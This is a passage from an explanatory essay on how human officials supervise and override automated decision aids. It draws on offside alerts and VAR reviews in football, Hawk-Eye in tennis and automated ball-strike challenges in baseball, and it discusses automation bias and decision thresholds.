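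Whether people use inhibition or excitation depends on how good the aid is. In *Automated decision aids*, Strickland, Loft and colleagues (2023) varied the aid's reliability in the same sort of task. People treated an unreliable aid's verdicts mainly as advice, but fed those of a highly reliable aid directly into their decisions, and those who did so more also reported trusting it more. People were more accurate than when working alone if the aid was right, and made more errors if it was wrong. Reviewing this research, Strickland, Boag and colleagues conclude that people rely largely on inhibition while the aid is no better than they are, and begin to use excitation once it is better. That seems sensible, but it also means that people are least likely to resist a very good aid on the rare occasions when it is wrong.

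A head start towards accepting the machine's verdict and a weaker drift towards overriding it can have the same effect at one pace of deciding and very different effects at another. In the two-boundary model, excitation and inhibition would both appear as a weaker drift towards overriding a wrong verdict. With boundaries at ±1, reducing the drift from 1 to about 0.3 gives a 64% chance of an override, the same as the head start did. If the supervisor takes more time and widens the boundaries to ±2, the chance rises to 95% with the head start but only to 77% with the weaker drift. If the supervisor hurries, with boundaries at ±0.6, it falls to 20% with the head start but only to 59% with the weaker drift. Extra time largely cancels a head start because its size is fixed, whereas advice that alters the drift keeps affecting the decision for as long as the person deliberates. If the advice swayed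 a supervisor so strongly that the overall drift was towards accepting the machine's errors, the supervisor would do worse with more time.

The fitted models don't completely settle which description is right. In one data set, a model in which advice changed how fast the running totals grew fit people's behaviour much better than one without that effect, but the comparison didn't include a model in which advice gave a head start instead. The amount of inhibition also varied. Participants in that experiment judged aircraft pairs, and in some blocks they also had to remember to respond differently to certain call signs. Inhibition was clear with this extra task and much less certain without it, and there was no good evidence of excitation in either case.

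The source of the advice may matter less than its quality. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* fitted the same kind of model to people deciding whether to agree with clinical advice, some labelled as coming from a human and some from an AI. In both experiments, evidence built up at the same speed whichever label the advice had.

In the aircraft experiment with the call signs, people set lower boundaries when the aid was switched on than when they worked alone. They also raised them by less to leave time for spotting the call signs. Having the aid was enough to make them settle for less evidence, even though they had no less time. In the illustration above, narrowing the boundaries from ±1 to ±0.6 more than doubles the number of wrong verdicts that a head start lets through.

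## Football officials: offside alerts and the pitch-side monitor

A footballer is in an offside position if, when a team-mate plays the ball, they are in the opponents' half and nearer the goal line than both the ball and the second-to-last defender. The goalkeeper counts as a defender. The player commits an offence if they then play the ball or interfere with an opponent.

An assistant referee judges offside from the touchline and signals it with a flag. The kick may come from far behind the line of defenders, so the assistant has to watch two places at once. At the men's World Cup of June and July 2026, an automated system did part of this work and sent its result as a sound to the assistant's earpiece, but the assistant could still keep the flag down.

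### From the video room to the touchline

The system, called semi-automated offside technology, uses 16 tracking cameras in each World Cup stadium, according to *Faster offside decisions, more stable referee body cams and more analysis opportunities* (2026) by FIFA, football's world governing body. At a smaller tournament six months earlier, the same kind of system used cameras that located 29 points on each player's body 50 times a second and a sensor in the ball that sent 500 readings a second (FIFA, 2025). The sensor detects when the ball is kicked, and the cameras show where everyone was at that moment. For the World Cup, FIFA also made a 3D scan of all 1,248 players.

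If a player was more than 10 cm offside, the assistant referee got an audio alert. The BBC's *No more delayed flag?* reported that the assistant still decided whether to raise the flag and might keep it down if they suspected a malfunction. FIFA, however, said it had built in safeguards against errors. The system couldn't detect the closest offsides, and it had trouble when players were on the ground or bunched together.

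According to FIFA (2022), the offside system at the 2022 World Cup used 12 cameras and sent its alerts only to the video room, where the video assistant referee (VAR), a match official who watches replays, works with a small team. These officials checked by hand the kick point the system selected and the offside line it drew before they told the referee. FIFA said this took a few seconds, and called the technology "semi-automated" because people had to validate each proposed decision.

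The 2026 design saves those seconds on clear offsides, but the assistant referee who now supervises the system has much less information than a video official did. The assistant hears a tone and has only a memory of what just happened on the pitch, while a video official could look at the line and the frame. FIFA kept the older arrangement for hard cases. At the 2025 Club World Cup, according to FIFA, the VAR still validated the system's information in these cases before anyone made a decision.

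A version between the two designs alerted assistants only to larger offsides, though accounts of it conflict. The BBC's report of June 2026 says the trigger was 50 cm at the Club World Cup and the Intercontinental Cup. A year earlier, just before the Club World Cup, the BBC's *Club World Cup officials get instant offside call* had said 10 cm. TNT Sports' *Updated semi-automated offside technology will be introduced at World Cup* (2026) places the 50 cm trigger at the 2022 World Cup, which can't be right if the alerts then went only to the video room. The later BBC report is probably more reliable, since it came out after the tournaments it describes.

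### What 40 centimetres change

A system that alerts officials when a player is more than 10 cm offside produces more alerts than one set to 50 cm, but the size of the increase depends on how far offside players usually are. If the margins were spread evenly from zero to two metres, the 50 cm trigger would catch 75% of offsides and the 10 cm trigger 95%. Forwards try to time their runs to stay level with the last defender, so small margins are probably more common than that, and the real increase is probably larger.

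The extra alerts are the ones an assistant is least able to check. If a forward sprints towards goal at 7 metres per second while a defender steps up the other way at 3, the gap between them changes by 10 metres every second. A forward who is 50 cm offside was therefore level a twentieth of a second earlier, and one who is 10 cm offside was level a hundredth of a second earlier. No assistant can time a distant kick that finely. Even the cameras take a reading only every fiftieth of a second, during which these two players move 20 cm relative to each other, so the system must estimate where they were between readings. An assistant can compare an alert with what they saw when the player is two metres offside, but at 15 cm they can only decide whether to trust it.

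The trigger distance also affects what an assistant can infer from silence. With a 50 cm trigger, a forward can be 40 cm offside without an alert, so the assistant has to keep judging. With a 10 cm trigger, silence suggests that the forward is onside or too close to call, so the assistant has less reason to look closely. But the system may also be silent because the players are bunched together, or because the offside player hasn't touched the ball. An assistant who has come to treat silence as an all-clear will miss those cases, which is the omission form of automation bias.

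The narrower trigger also reduces the time available for doubt. Before these alerts, an unsure assistant referee often kept the flag down until the attack was over. The *Video Assistant Referee (VAR) protocol* from the International Football Association Board (IFAB), which writes the laws of the game, permits this delay only when a player is about to score or has a clear run towards the penalty area. The delay is allowed because a wrong flag stops an attack that cannot be restored, whereas the VAR can cancel a goal that follows a missed offside.

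Pierluigi Collina, who chairs FIFA's referees' committee, told the BBC in 2025 that assistants had taken too far their instruction to keep the flag down in case of doubt. He said the doubt had grown "bigger and bigger and bigger", even though a top assistant should have no doubt about an offside of two metres. In other words, assistants wanted more evidence before making a call themselves because a later check existed. Players risked injury as they went on sprinting and colliding in attacks that were already void. In FIFA's *A new experience* (2025), Collina spoke of players running 40 metres before the flag went up. In May 2025 the Nottingham Forest striker Taiwo Awoniyi hit a goalpost at the end of one such move, and doctors placed him in an induced coma.

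An alert lets the assistant referee stop play at once. Daily Sabah's *FIFA eyes ref body cams, faster offside calls for 2026 World Cup* quotes FIFA's director of innovation, Johannes Holzmüller, as saying there had been "virtually no additional delay" for positional offside at the Club World Cup. When the trigger was 50 cm, assistants still had to wait, unsure of the call, if the margin was smaller than that. The 10 cm trigger limits this to margins under 10 cm and cases the system can't handle.

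### When an assistant should ignore the alert

The assistant referee's best reason to override the system is information the system lacks. The system measures position but doesn't judge whether a player interfered with an opponent without touching the ball, for instance by standing in the goalkeeper's line of sight. This limitation matters mostly when there is no alert. When there is one, the assistant may know something that suggests a fault, such as that the player apparently picked out was nowhere near the last defender, or that nothing relevant was happening at the time.

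The break-even formula given earlier shows how strong such a sign needs to be. Suppose one alert in a thousand is wrong, and wrongly stopping a promising attack is 20 times as bad as letting play run on after a real offside. Correct alerts are 999 times as common as wrong ones, and dividing by 20 gives about 50, so the assistant should keep the flag down only on a sign at least 50 times as likely with a wrong alert as with a correct one. A feeling that the forward looked level is far too weak when the margin is 15 cm, since a correct alert would often produce the same feeling. A clear view of the forward two metres onside is probably strong enough. Both inputs are invented, but with any plausible values the assistant should usually obey the alert and watch for gross faults instead of trying to judge close calls again.

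### Qatar against Switzerland

On 13 June 2026, Switzerland's Remo Freuler lifted the ball over the Qatar goalkeeper, Mahmoud Abunada, who ran into him. The referee, Said Martinez, gave a penalty. Nobody disputed the foul, but if Freuler had been offside just before it, the penalty should not have stood. Many people who saw television replays thought he was. The officials checked, found no offside and let the decision stand. Breel Embolo scored the penalty in the 17th minute, as Bundesliga reported, and the match finished 1–1.

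Viewers did not see the 3D animation they expected, with lifelike figures of the players and a line across the pitch. FIFA had been showing these animations even for decisions that were not close. The former England defender Gary Neville, working for the British broadcaster ITV, said that everyone in the studio thought Freuler was offside and that withholding the evidence was "like a dictatorship".

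A brief technical outage "prevented the onside animation graphic from being generated" before a penalty in Switzerland vs Qatar, according to a FIFA statement published in full in FourFourTwo's *FIFA statement confirms cause of 'distrustful' VAR error in Switzerland vs Qatar*. The statement says that the VAR's workflow "was not affected" and that the lines the VAR used did not show the attacker offside in either of the two situations just before the penalty. BBC News' *Was this offside?* (2026) reports that more than four hours passed before there was an explanation.

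According to FIFA, the failure was in the picture meant for the public. The officials relied on the VAR's lines, which FIFA described as normal procedure. It did not specify whether the system had produced those lines, as in the 2022 workflow, or the VAR had drawn them by hand. BBC News noted that domestic leagues fall back on drawn lines when the more advanced technology fails, and that may have happened here. The difference matters for judging the check because a hand-drawn line depends on someone choosing the right frame and body part. FIFA later released two still images with lines on them, which BBC News found unconvincing, but did not release the animation.

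None of this shows that the decision was wrong. FourFourTwo's headline calls it a VAR error, but the article places the error in producing the graphic. The margin appears to have been under 10 cm, in which case no alert would have sounded even with everything working. An assistant referee hears no alert if the player is onside, if the player is offside by a few centimetres, or if the system has stopped running. If an outage ever affects the alerts, the assistant needs some other signal that they are down.

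The VAR and spectators normally see nearly the same thing, but the outage also left spectators without their version. The VAR needs the kick point and the line to decide, so it gets them first. Spectators get an animation that FIFA builds afterwards from the same position data. They treat the animation as proof, so when it was missing they inferred that the check had gone wrong. DPA's *FIFA says no offside before Swiss penalty but viewers don't see lines* (2026) describes both viewers and experts as puzzled. Releasing the VAR's own lines within a minute or two might not have convinced Neville, but it would have given him specific evidence to dispute.

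### A prompt from a colleague

Most fouls, unlike offside position, cannot be settled by measurement. Zglinski (2020), in *Rules, Standards, and the Video Assistant Referee in Football*, divides football's laws into rules and looser standards, and argues that the success of a technological aid depends on which kind it is used to apply. For decisions that call for judgement, such as how violent a tackle was, the referee usually watches the replay on a screen beside the pitch. The video assistant referee (VAR) who prompts this review is a person, so the referee has no automated judgement to override. The choice is still much the same, because someone with better equipment suggests that the referee is wrong, and the referee can agree or refuse.

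IFAB's protocol limits the VAR to goals, penalties, direct red cards and mistaken identity, with a few recent additions such as a red card that results from a clearly incorrect second yellow. The referee must first make a decision as if there were no VAR. The protocol forbids leaving the decision to the video, because IFAB expects that doing so would make officials indecisive, produce too many reviews and cause serious trouble if the technology failed. The VAR automatically checks every relevant incident and usually stays silent. If the check indicates a "clear and obvious error" or a "serious missed incident", the VAR describes what the replay shows and recommends a review. The referee decides whether to hold one, may ask for other angles or speeds, and makes the final decision.

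Spitz, Wagemans and colleagues (2021), in *Video assistant referees (VAR)*, counted 9,732 checks in 2,195 matches across 13 countries. The median check took 22 seconds, and 795 checks (8%) led to a review. Reviews took 62 seconds when the referee went to the monitor and 15 seconds when the VAR passed on the information. The share of correct decisions rose from 92.1% to 98.3%, although the study excluded "grey zone" incidents on which experts disagreed. The matches date from 2016 to 2018, and the protocol has changed since.

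"Clear and obvious" is a threshold in the signal detection sense, and under it officials deliberately leave some wrong decisions alone. After each round of Premier League matches, a panel votes on key incidents, and the league publishes the results (Premier League, 2026). In one case from September 2026, Leeds defender Jayden Bogle stepped on the foot of Brentford's Kevin Schade, and the referee gave no penalty. The panel voted 4–1 that he should have given one, but 3–2 that the VAR was right not to intervene, because the mistake wasn't clear and obvious. A week earlier, by contrast, the panel had voted 5–0 both that a Villa player deserved a red card for kicking an opponent and that the VAR was right to intervene (Premier League, 2026).

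### Ninety-five per cent

Referees who go to the pitch-side monitor rarely reject the suggestion to change their decision. In *Psychology at the screen*, Walker, Staniforth and colleagues (2026) examined Sky Sports' reports on all 1,520 Premier League matches from the 2021–22 season to 2024–25 and found 250 visits to the monitor. The referee changed the original decision in 233 of them and kept it in 12. In the other five, the referee hadn't seen the incident when it happened, so there was no decision to change. Excluding those five, referees changed their decision 95.1% of the time.

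Walker and colleagues then tested five possible predictors of which calls stood: crowd size, the score, the minute, the season and whether the decision concerned the home team. None predicted the outcome, but they acknowledge that the test had little chance of finding an effect because only 12 calls stood. The estimated odds of a call standing were about 2.5 times as high when it concerned the home team, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 9.8, which is compatible with a sizeable increase, a smaller decrease or no effect. The statistical model classified 95.1% of cases correctly, the same percentage as guessing "changed" every time.

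Nine of the 12 decisions that stood after review concerned the home team. Walker and colleagues suggest that the monitor's position, often a few yards from home supporters, might make referees more reluctant to change those calls, and they propose moving it into the tunnel. But 60% of all the reviewed decisions concerned the home team, so about seven of the 12 would be expected to, and nine or more would do so by chance nearly a quarter of the time. A decision that concerned the home team also didn't necessarily favour it. Böttger and Vischer (2024) studied a much larger sample, 1,880 reviewed situations from 2,448 matches, and found bias that the VAR corrected only to a limited extent. Their finding doesn't establish whether any of the remaining bias arises at the monitor, since a biased call also stands when the VAR doesn't recommend a review.

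The 95% figure can't show whether referees defer to the VAR, changing a decision because a colleague has told them it is wrong. VARs recommend a review only when they already suspect a clear error, so if they are good at their job, nearly every recommendation should end in a changed decision. A referee with perfect judgement could therefore have the same record as a referee with none. The table covers the 245 reviews and assumes that all 12 refusals were justified.

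| Share of recommendations that were right | Mistaken recommendations | Mistaken ones the referee accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 12 | 0 |
| 90% | 25 | 13 (52%) |
| 80% | 49 | 37 (76%) |

Referees catch every mistaken recommendation in the top row and accept three-quarters of them in the bottom row, yet both rows give 95%. The problem with agreement rates recurs here and is more acute, because the cases have been selected for being doubtful.

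To tell the table's rows apart, someone has to judge independently which recommendations were mistaken. The Premier League's panel does something close to this. In the first half of the 2025–26 season, it counted 13 VAR errors, of which 11 were failures to intervene and two were incorrect interventions (BBC, 2026). In all, 47 decisions were overturned in that period. By the end of the season there had been 25 errors, three of them incorrect interventions, according to a BBC Sport report carried by Adomonline. These figures are from a later season than Walker and colleagues' data, and the 47 include decisions changed without a trip to the monitor. Still, they favour the top of the table, since VARs' recommendations seem to be right most of the time and VARs seem to err more often by failing to intervene.

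That makes deference less harmful, but referees may still defer. Measuring deference would require counting the mistaken recommendations that referees rejected as well as those they accepted. If referees rejected two in a season and accepted three, they would have caught 40% of their colleagues' mistakes. With so few cases a year, it would take many seasons to get a stable figure. The panel's judgements are also imperfect, since it votes knowing what the officials did and can split 3–2.

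An experiment would be quicker. Referees could judge the same incidents on video, with a randomly chosen half told that a VAR had recommended a review. Some of these recommendations would be for calls that were correct. The effect of the recommendation would be the difference between the two groups in the share of correct calls they changed.

Dutch football offers a rougher comparison. Garretsen, Stoker and colleagues (2024), in *Who Rules in Times of the Video Assistant Referee?*, examined 531 top-division matches from 2019 to 2021. The VAR and the referee there come from the same pool of officials and often swap roles. Younger, less experienced and lower-ranked VARs recommended more reviews, and referees more often kept their original decision after those reviews. The second finding suggests that referees don't simply obey the VAR. They may have recognised weaker recommendations, or given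 less weight to recommendations from junior colleagues. Garretsen and colleagues found no effect of the difference in rank between the two officials, which is weak evidence against the second explanation.

The result is less secure because the second analysis may have counted by match. Both analyses have 531 observations, the number of matches, although about 40% of the matches had no VAR incident. If the second analysis did count by match, a VAR who asked for more reviews would produce more confirmations simply by giving the referee more chances to confirm.

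### What slow motion does to a foul

The VAR chooses the angle and playback speed before the referee looks at the monitor. IFAB's protocol restricts slow motion mainly to facts, such as where contact took place or whether the ball went out. Officials should use normal speed to judge how intense a challenge was or whether a handball was an offence. The worry is that slow motion makes a player seem to have had more time to think, and so to have acted deliberately.

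The first evidence for this came from an experiment by Caruso and colleagues, which Mather and Breivik summarise in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?* (2020). Online volunteers watched an illegal tackle from American football. Those who saw it in slow motion thought the player had had more time and were more inclined to think he had acted on purpose. But the experiment used only one clip, and the volunteers had no special knowledge of the sport.

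Mather and Breivik summarise an earlier study of football officials that found no difference in accuracy between slow motion and normal speed, but higher odds of a harsher decision in slow motion. Slow motion seems to have lowered the officials' threshold for a harsher decision, with little change in how well they distinguished between incidents.

Mather and Breivik tested 80 of the 100 professional officials who then worked in England's top two divisions. They used 60 incidents from foreign leagues so that nobody would recognise them. The original referees had treated 20 as plain fouls, 20 as yellow-card offences and 20 as red-card offences. Each official watched every incident twice in a row, either twice at normal speed, twice at quarter speed or once at each, then rated the contact, decided whether it was deliberate and chose a punishment.

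Slow motion did not make the officials see more intent overall. They called 54% of incidents deliberate after two slow clips and 56% after two at normal speed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But in slow motion, red-card incidents tended to look worse and yellow-card incidents milder, which may help a referee decide between the two cards, the distinction that matters most in a VAR review. Plain fouls also tended to look worse, which may make them harder to tell from yellow-card offences.

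Two features of the experiment limit that conclusion. Mather and Breivik measured seriousness by the original referee's decision, which could be wrong. They also made every clip six seconds long, so a quarter-speed clip covered only a second and a half of play and showed less of the run-up and the aftermath. They chose this because real reviews tend to work the same way, but the missing context, rather than the speed, may have caused some of the effect.

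The order of the clips made little difference, except that officials rated contact as heavier when the slow clip came first. Mather and Breivik cite other studies which found that normal movement can look up to 30% faster after people watch slow motion for a while. A referee who asks to see a tackle "at full speed" after several slow replays may therefore see it as faster than it looked on the pitch.

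Where a clip begins can matter as much as its playback speed. In Norway's 2–1 extra-time loss at the 2026 World Cup, officials disallowed a goal after reviewing a push by Norway's Erling Haaland on an opponent, Anderson, before a corner. According to Western University (2026), the review did not appear to include the moments just before the push, when Anderson had also been grappling with Haaland. The push did happen, and the decision may well have been right, but a referee who sees a clip that starts with the push cannot tell from the screen alone whether it was a response to something.

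## Tennis and baseball: how calls change when a machine can reverse them

In the cases so far, a person may override a machine's judgement. Tennis adopted the opposite arrangement in 2006, and Major League Baseball followed in 2026. An official makes the first call, a player may appeal it, and the machine's decision is final.

Cameras in these sports measure where every ball went, even when nobody appealed the call. Researchers can use these measurements to identify wrong calls and see whether officials became more accurate or merely began to make different mistakes.

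### Hawk-Eye and the closest balls

A tennis ball is in if any part of it touches the line. Hawk-Eye, a system of six to ten cameras, estimates where the ball landed with an average error of 3.6 mm. Under the 2006 rules, a player could challenge a call, and a screen in the stadium would show Hawk-Eye's result. Players had two or three challenges per set and lost one only if the official had been right.

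Hawk-Eye was already recording ball positions at some tournaments before players could challenge calls, so *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) could compare 109 men's matches without review and 589 with it, all from 2005 to 2008. The Hawk-Eye records didn't include the officials' calls, so the researchers inferred them from where the ball landed and who won the point. If a ball landed out but its hitter won the point, the officials must have treated it as in. If the last ball of a point landed in but its hitter lost, they must have called it out. Match records of challenges showed which calls Hawk-Eye had reversed, and the researchers checked their method against video of 43 matches.

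Officials called more of the closest balls in when review was in place. Without review, they mistakenly called "in" on about 25% of balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line. With review, that rate rose by 8.6 percentage points, while the rate of mistaken "out" calls on balls up to 20 mm inside fell by 4.1 points. Neither change is conclusive alone. If review had no effect, chance would produce a difference as large as the first about 5% of the time and as large as the second about 26% of the time. Comparing the two sides of the line gives stronger evidence. The change in the error rate just outside the line exceeded the average change in the first 40 mm inside by 14.5 points, and chance would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time.

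Almog and colleagues found no overall sign that officials take less care when they expect a machine to catch their mistakes. Within 100 mm of the line, the error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, a difference small enough to be chance. But for serves within 20 mm of the line, the error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points.

These are the raw counts, without adjustment for differences between the matches:

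| Per 100 calls within 100 mm of the line | Mistaken "in" | Mistaken "out" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without review | 5.6 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| With review, before any reversal | 6.2 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| With review, after reversals | 4.1 | 4.9 | 9.0 |

In signal detection terms, officials' sensitivity was about 2.2 without review and 2.3 with it. Their threshold for calling a ball in fell from 0.06 to −0.04, so they went from leaning slightly towards "out" to slightly towards "in". The shift looks small because most balls within 100 mm of the line are fairly easy to call.

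If officials had kept calling as before, a predicted 10.2 mistakes per 100 calls would have remained after Hawk-Eye's corrections, instead of the actual 9.0. Hawk-Eye therefore came with a larger improvement than its corrections alone would have produced, provided that mistaken "in" and "out" calls matter equally. Almog and colleagues calculate that if a mistaken "in" call did more than about four times as much damage as a mistaken "out" call, the change in officials' behaviour would make the system less valuable than predicted.

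### Why a wrong "out" costs more

When Hawk-Eye shows that a ball called "in" during a rally was out, the challenger wins the point. Reversing an "out" call is more complicated because the call has already stopped play. The umpire must judge whether the opponent could have returned the ball, then award the point or order a replay, and the players may dispute that ruling too. Almog and colleagues suggest that officials called more balls in to avoid such arguments. Football's assistant referees sometimes delay their flags for a related reason.

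A simple calculation shows how much worse a reversed "out" call would have to be. Suppose any mistake costs the official one unit of discomfort, and a public reversal adds r(in) or r(out), depending on the call. Hawk-Eye reversed 33.8% of mistaken "in" calls and 21.6% of mistaken "out" calls within 100 mm of the line. If p is the chance that the ball was in, the official should call it in when

p × (1 + 0.216 × r(out)) > (1 − p) × (1 + 0.338 × r(in))

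If each reversal adds one unit of unpleasantness, the official should call a ball "in" only when at least 52% sure. Fear of having a mistake exposed would alone push officials slightly towards "out", because players got more of the mistaken "in" calls reversed. If reversing an "out" call adds three units, the required certainty falls to 45%. Officials should favour "in" once a reversed "out" call is about 1.6 times as unpleasant as a reversed "in" call. These calculations rely on the average reversal rates also applying to the closest balls.

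Officials' calls within matches fit this explanation. After Hawk-Eye reversed an "out" call, officials called more of the later close balls in, and after it reversed an "in" call, they called fewer in. The increase was larger than the decrease, by about nine percentage points per reversal in the simplest statistical model.

But public reversals may also have taught officials to correct a bias toward calling balls out. Without review, they called only 43% of balls within 20 mm of the line "in", compared with 49% with review. According to NBC Los Angeles' *Scientific Study Advises Tennis Players to Protest More "Out" Calls*, the psychologist David Whitney and colleagues studied 57 matches from Wimbledon in 2007 and found that officials erred more often by calling balls out, which the researchers attributed to a bias in how people see moving objects. If officials had learned to correct for this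 bias, they should have become more accurate on the closest balls, but on serves they became less accurate.

Tournaments did not receive Hawk-Eye at random, and nearly all the matches without review came earlier. When the researchers compared only events observed both with and without review, the 14.5-point gap shrank to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically clear. They also couldn't identify individual officials. A leading official of the time told them that umpires had not been instructed to call more balls in, which makes it less likely that such an instruction explains the gap. If fear of a dispute did move the threshold, it did so by making one kind of error worse for the official personally, whereas a recommendation can make an error less damaging to a judge who uses the recommendation to deflect blame.

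### A smaller strike zone

When a baseball batter doesn't swing, the umpire behind home plate calls the pitch a strike if it passed through the strike zone and a ball if it didn't. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let the batter walk to first base. Since 2026, the batter, pitcher or catcher has been able to challenge the call immediately by tapping their head. The Automated Ball-Strike system (ABS) then shows where the pitch went and makes the final ruling. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps any that succeed.

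*When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.1 million called pitches from 2015 to August 2026 and 8,447 challenges from the 2026 season. ABS overturned 53.6% of the challenged calls. *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (Blum, 2026) reported a figure of 54% for the full season. Players challenge the calls they think are wrong, so these figures don't mean that umpires are wrong half the time.

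To separate threshold from sensitivity, Lee and colleagues fitted a curve at each edge of the zone:

chance of a strike call = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(d + α) ÷ σ))

Here d is the pitch's distance inside the edge in inches, negative for pitches outside. α is how far beyond the edge the umpire's own boundary lies, and σ is how gradually calls change from ball to strike around that boundary. If α is 0 and σ is 1, the umpire calls a strike on 73% of pitches an inch inside the edge and 27% of those an inch outside. Raising α makes the umpire more likely to call strikes, while lowering σ makes the umpire better at telling pitches apart.

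In 2026, α fell below its trend from the previous 11 seasons, both for the whole zone and at every edge except the top. This means umpires had begun to require more evidence before calling a strike. The sharpness of their boundary, σ, continued on its existing trend.

Umpires called strikes on 25% of four-seam fastballs, the most common pitch in the sample, that passed outside the zone but within about three inches of its edge. The average in 2015–25 was 42%. For four-seam fastballs inside the zone and equally close to the edge, the share called balls stayed at about 15%. Being stricter about calling strikes should have raised that share, but umpires had also been getting better for years at telling balls from strikes, which probably offset the rise.

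The league complicated the comparison by changing the definition of the strike zone in the same season. The traditional zone was a three-dimensional space whose top and bottom depended on the batter's stance. The ABS zone is a flat rectangle above the middle of home plate, 17 inches wide and reaching from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height. Lee and colleagues measured every season against this rectangle and recalculated where older pitches had crossed the middle of the plate. This keeps a change in measurement from looking like a change in umpiring, but it doesn't show why umpires' calls changed. Umpires may have been trying to avoid reversals or simply applying the new zone. Every umpire got both changes at once, so there is no comparison group to separate their effects. The old 42% is also not a true error rate, because umpires in 2015 had not been asked to apply the 2026 rectangle.

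Umpires in 2026 still adjusted the strike zone to the count, calling their largest zone at three balls and no strikes and their smallest at no balls and two strikes. *What Does it Take to Call a Strike?*, Green and Daniels's study of over a million calls from 2009 to 2011, had found that umpires called a smaller zone when the batter had two strikes and a larger one when the batter had three balls. In the corners of the zone, having two strikes lowered the chance of another strike call by as much as 19 percentage points. Batters with several All-Star selections had generally faced a smaller zone than others in earlier seasons, but this difference narrowed in 2026.

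### What umpires do after a reversal

Lee and colleagues also followed umpires through the rest of a game after ABS had reversed one of their calls. They compared these umpires with others whose calls ABS had upheld, because both groups had been through a public review. After ABS changed a ball to a strike, umpires called a slightly larger strike zone, mostly at the edge where they had made the mistake. After it changed a strike to a ball, the zone seemed to shrink, but that result could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues found neither adjustment at the start of the umpire's next game, though their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small lasting effect.

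A short-lived response may be sensible, because one wrong call is weak evidence that an umpire's whole boundary is in the wrong place. The corrections are also a biased sample, because ABS publicly corrects only the calls that players contest. An umpire could repeat the same mistake all evening without seeing it corrected on the screen.

The threat of reversal can also become one-sided during a game, for instance when one team has lost both its challenges and the other still has them. According to Almog and colleagues' summary, *Avoiding Being Caught* (Michopoulos, Newberry and colleagues, 2026) showed that this kind of uneven pressure can shift umpires' thresholds within games. An umpire who wanted to avoid reversals would give close pitches to the team that could still appeal, which would be a more serious problem than a smaller zone for everyone. Evidence of this kind also helps with the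 question Lee and colleagues couldn't settle, because the new zone definition applies equally to both teams and can't explain a difference between them.

A test for such favouritism has to use the umpire's original calls, because final calls also reflect successful challenges. An analysis on the fan site Razzball found that 17.8% of borderline strike calls against a team's hitters were wrong when the team had no challenges left, compared with 13.3% when it still had both. Some gap would appear in final calls even if umpires treated every team identically, because a team without challenges can't get wrong calls reversed.

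### When a challenge is worth using

Players decide which calls the machine reviews, and they have a limited number of chances to ask. Abramitzky, Einav and colleagues (2012), in *On the Optimality of Line Call Challenges in Professional Tennis*, set out the trade-off. Let G be how much a reversal would raise the player's chance of winning the match, K the value of keeping the challenge for later, and q the chance that the challenge succeeds. A successful challenge gains G, and an unsuccessful one loses K. The player should therefore challenge if q × G is greater than (1 − q) × K, or equivalently if

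q > K ÷ (G + K)

Suppose that keeping the challenge raises the player's chance of winning by half a percentage point. That number is invented but plausible, since Abramitzky and colleagues estimate that the right to challenge throughout a match raises it by about 1.6 percentage points.

| Situation | Gain from a reversal (G) | Value of keeping the challenge (K) | Challenge if the chance of success is above |
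|---|---|---|---|
| Important point | 5 points | 0.5 points | 9% |
| Less important point | 0.5 points | 0.5 points | 50% |
| Nearly irrelevant point | 0.1 points | 0.5 points | 83% |
| Point that would lose the set | 5 points | 0 | 0% |

A gain of five points is about average for the challenges in the data. In the last row, saving the challenge has no value because unused challenges expire when the set ends, so the player should challenge if there is any chance of success.

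A player who follows this rule will lose many challenges. In the main sample of 2,008 challenges from 2006 to 2008, 38% succeeded. Abramitzky and colleagues had no data on the calls that players accepted, so they used success rates to infer how readily players challenged. At 40–0, when one player is far ahead in a game, 56% of challenges succeeded, compared with 33% at 40–40 and 27% in tiebreaks, which decide a level set. Players were evidently willing to challenge with a lower chance of success when more was at stake, which is consistent with the rule.

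Players still challenged somewhat too rarely, but Abramitzky and colleagues estimate that the players gained about 97% of what they could have gained by using their challenges perfectly. The estimate ranges from 89% to almost 100% under other assumptions about how uncertain the players were. If players had made the same number of challenges regardless of how important the point was, they would have gained about 75%.

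Players may be cautious partly because a failed challenge is embarrassing in front of a crowd. Their caution varied. The psychologist George Mather found that one top-ten player made seven challenges in 15 tournaments while another made 52, according to the University of Sussex (2008). A player can get a high success rate, which commentators often treat as a sign of skill, by contesting only blatant mistakes.

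### Wrong calls that players leave alone

Even with challenges available, players left most wrong calls standing. In the Hawk-Eye data, about two-thirds of mistaken "in" calls and more than three-quarters of mistaken "out" calls within 100 mm of the line went uncorrected. Players very rarely ran out of challenges, so the limit on their number can't have directly prevented many corrections, although players may have passed up some corrections to save a challenge.

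The difference between the two kinds of call may come partly from the replay rule. If reversing an "out" call leads only to a replay, the player gains a chance to win the point, not the point itself. In the example above, halving a gain of one percentage point would raise the required chance of success from 33% to 50%. Abramitzky and colleagues found that challenges to "out" calls succeeded more often, which fits the idea that players need to be more confident before making them. The higher success rate also fits Whitney's finding that officials made more mistakes on "out" calls, which is why he advised players to focus their challenges there.

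Baseball players also leave many calls unchallenged that they could have reversed. Lee and colleagues examined 146,725 calls that a team could have challenged. Players challenged 5% of them. When a call was wrong by one to three inches, enough for ABS to reverse it, batters challenged about 19% to 30% of the time and the fielding side about 31% to 65%. The rates generally rose with the size of the mistake.

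The limit on challenges explains little of this. Teams with one challenge left were only slightly more cautious than teams with two, and mainly when success already looked likely. What players could see seems to have mattered more. Lee and colleagues built one model that predicted reversals from the exact position of the pitch and another that used only information available to players at the time. Players' challenges followed the second model's predictions much more closely.

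Catchers seem to be the best judges of when to challenge a call. By mid-June, 59% of their challenges had succeeded, compared with 47% of batters' and 35% of pitchers', according to Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*. Pitchers had made only 92 challenges, so their figure is uncertain. Catchers, who crouch behind the plate and receive the ball, can probably tell wrong calls from right ones better than batters can. If they were only more cautious, their side should have contested a smaller share of the calls it could have won than batters did, but it contested a larger share.

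## Pilots and air-defence crews: seconds to obey or refuse a machine

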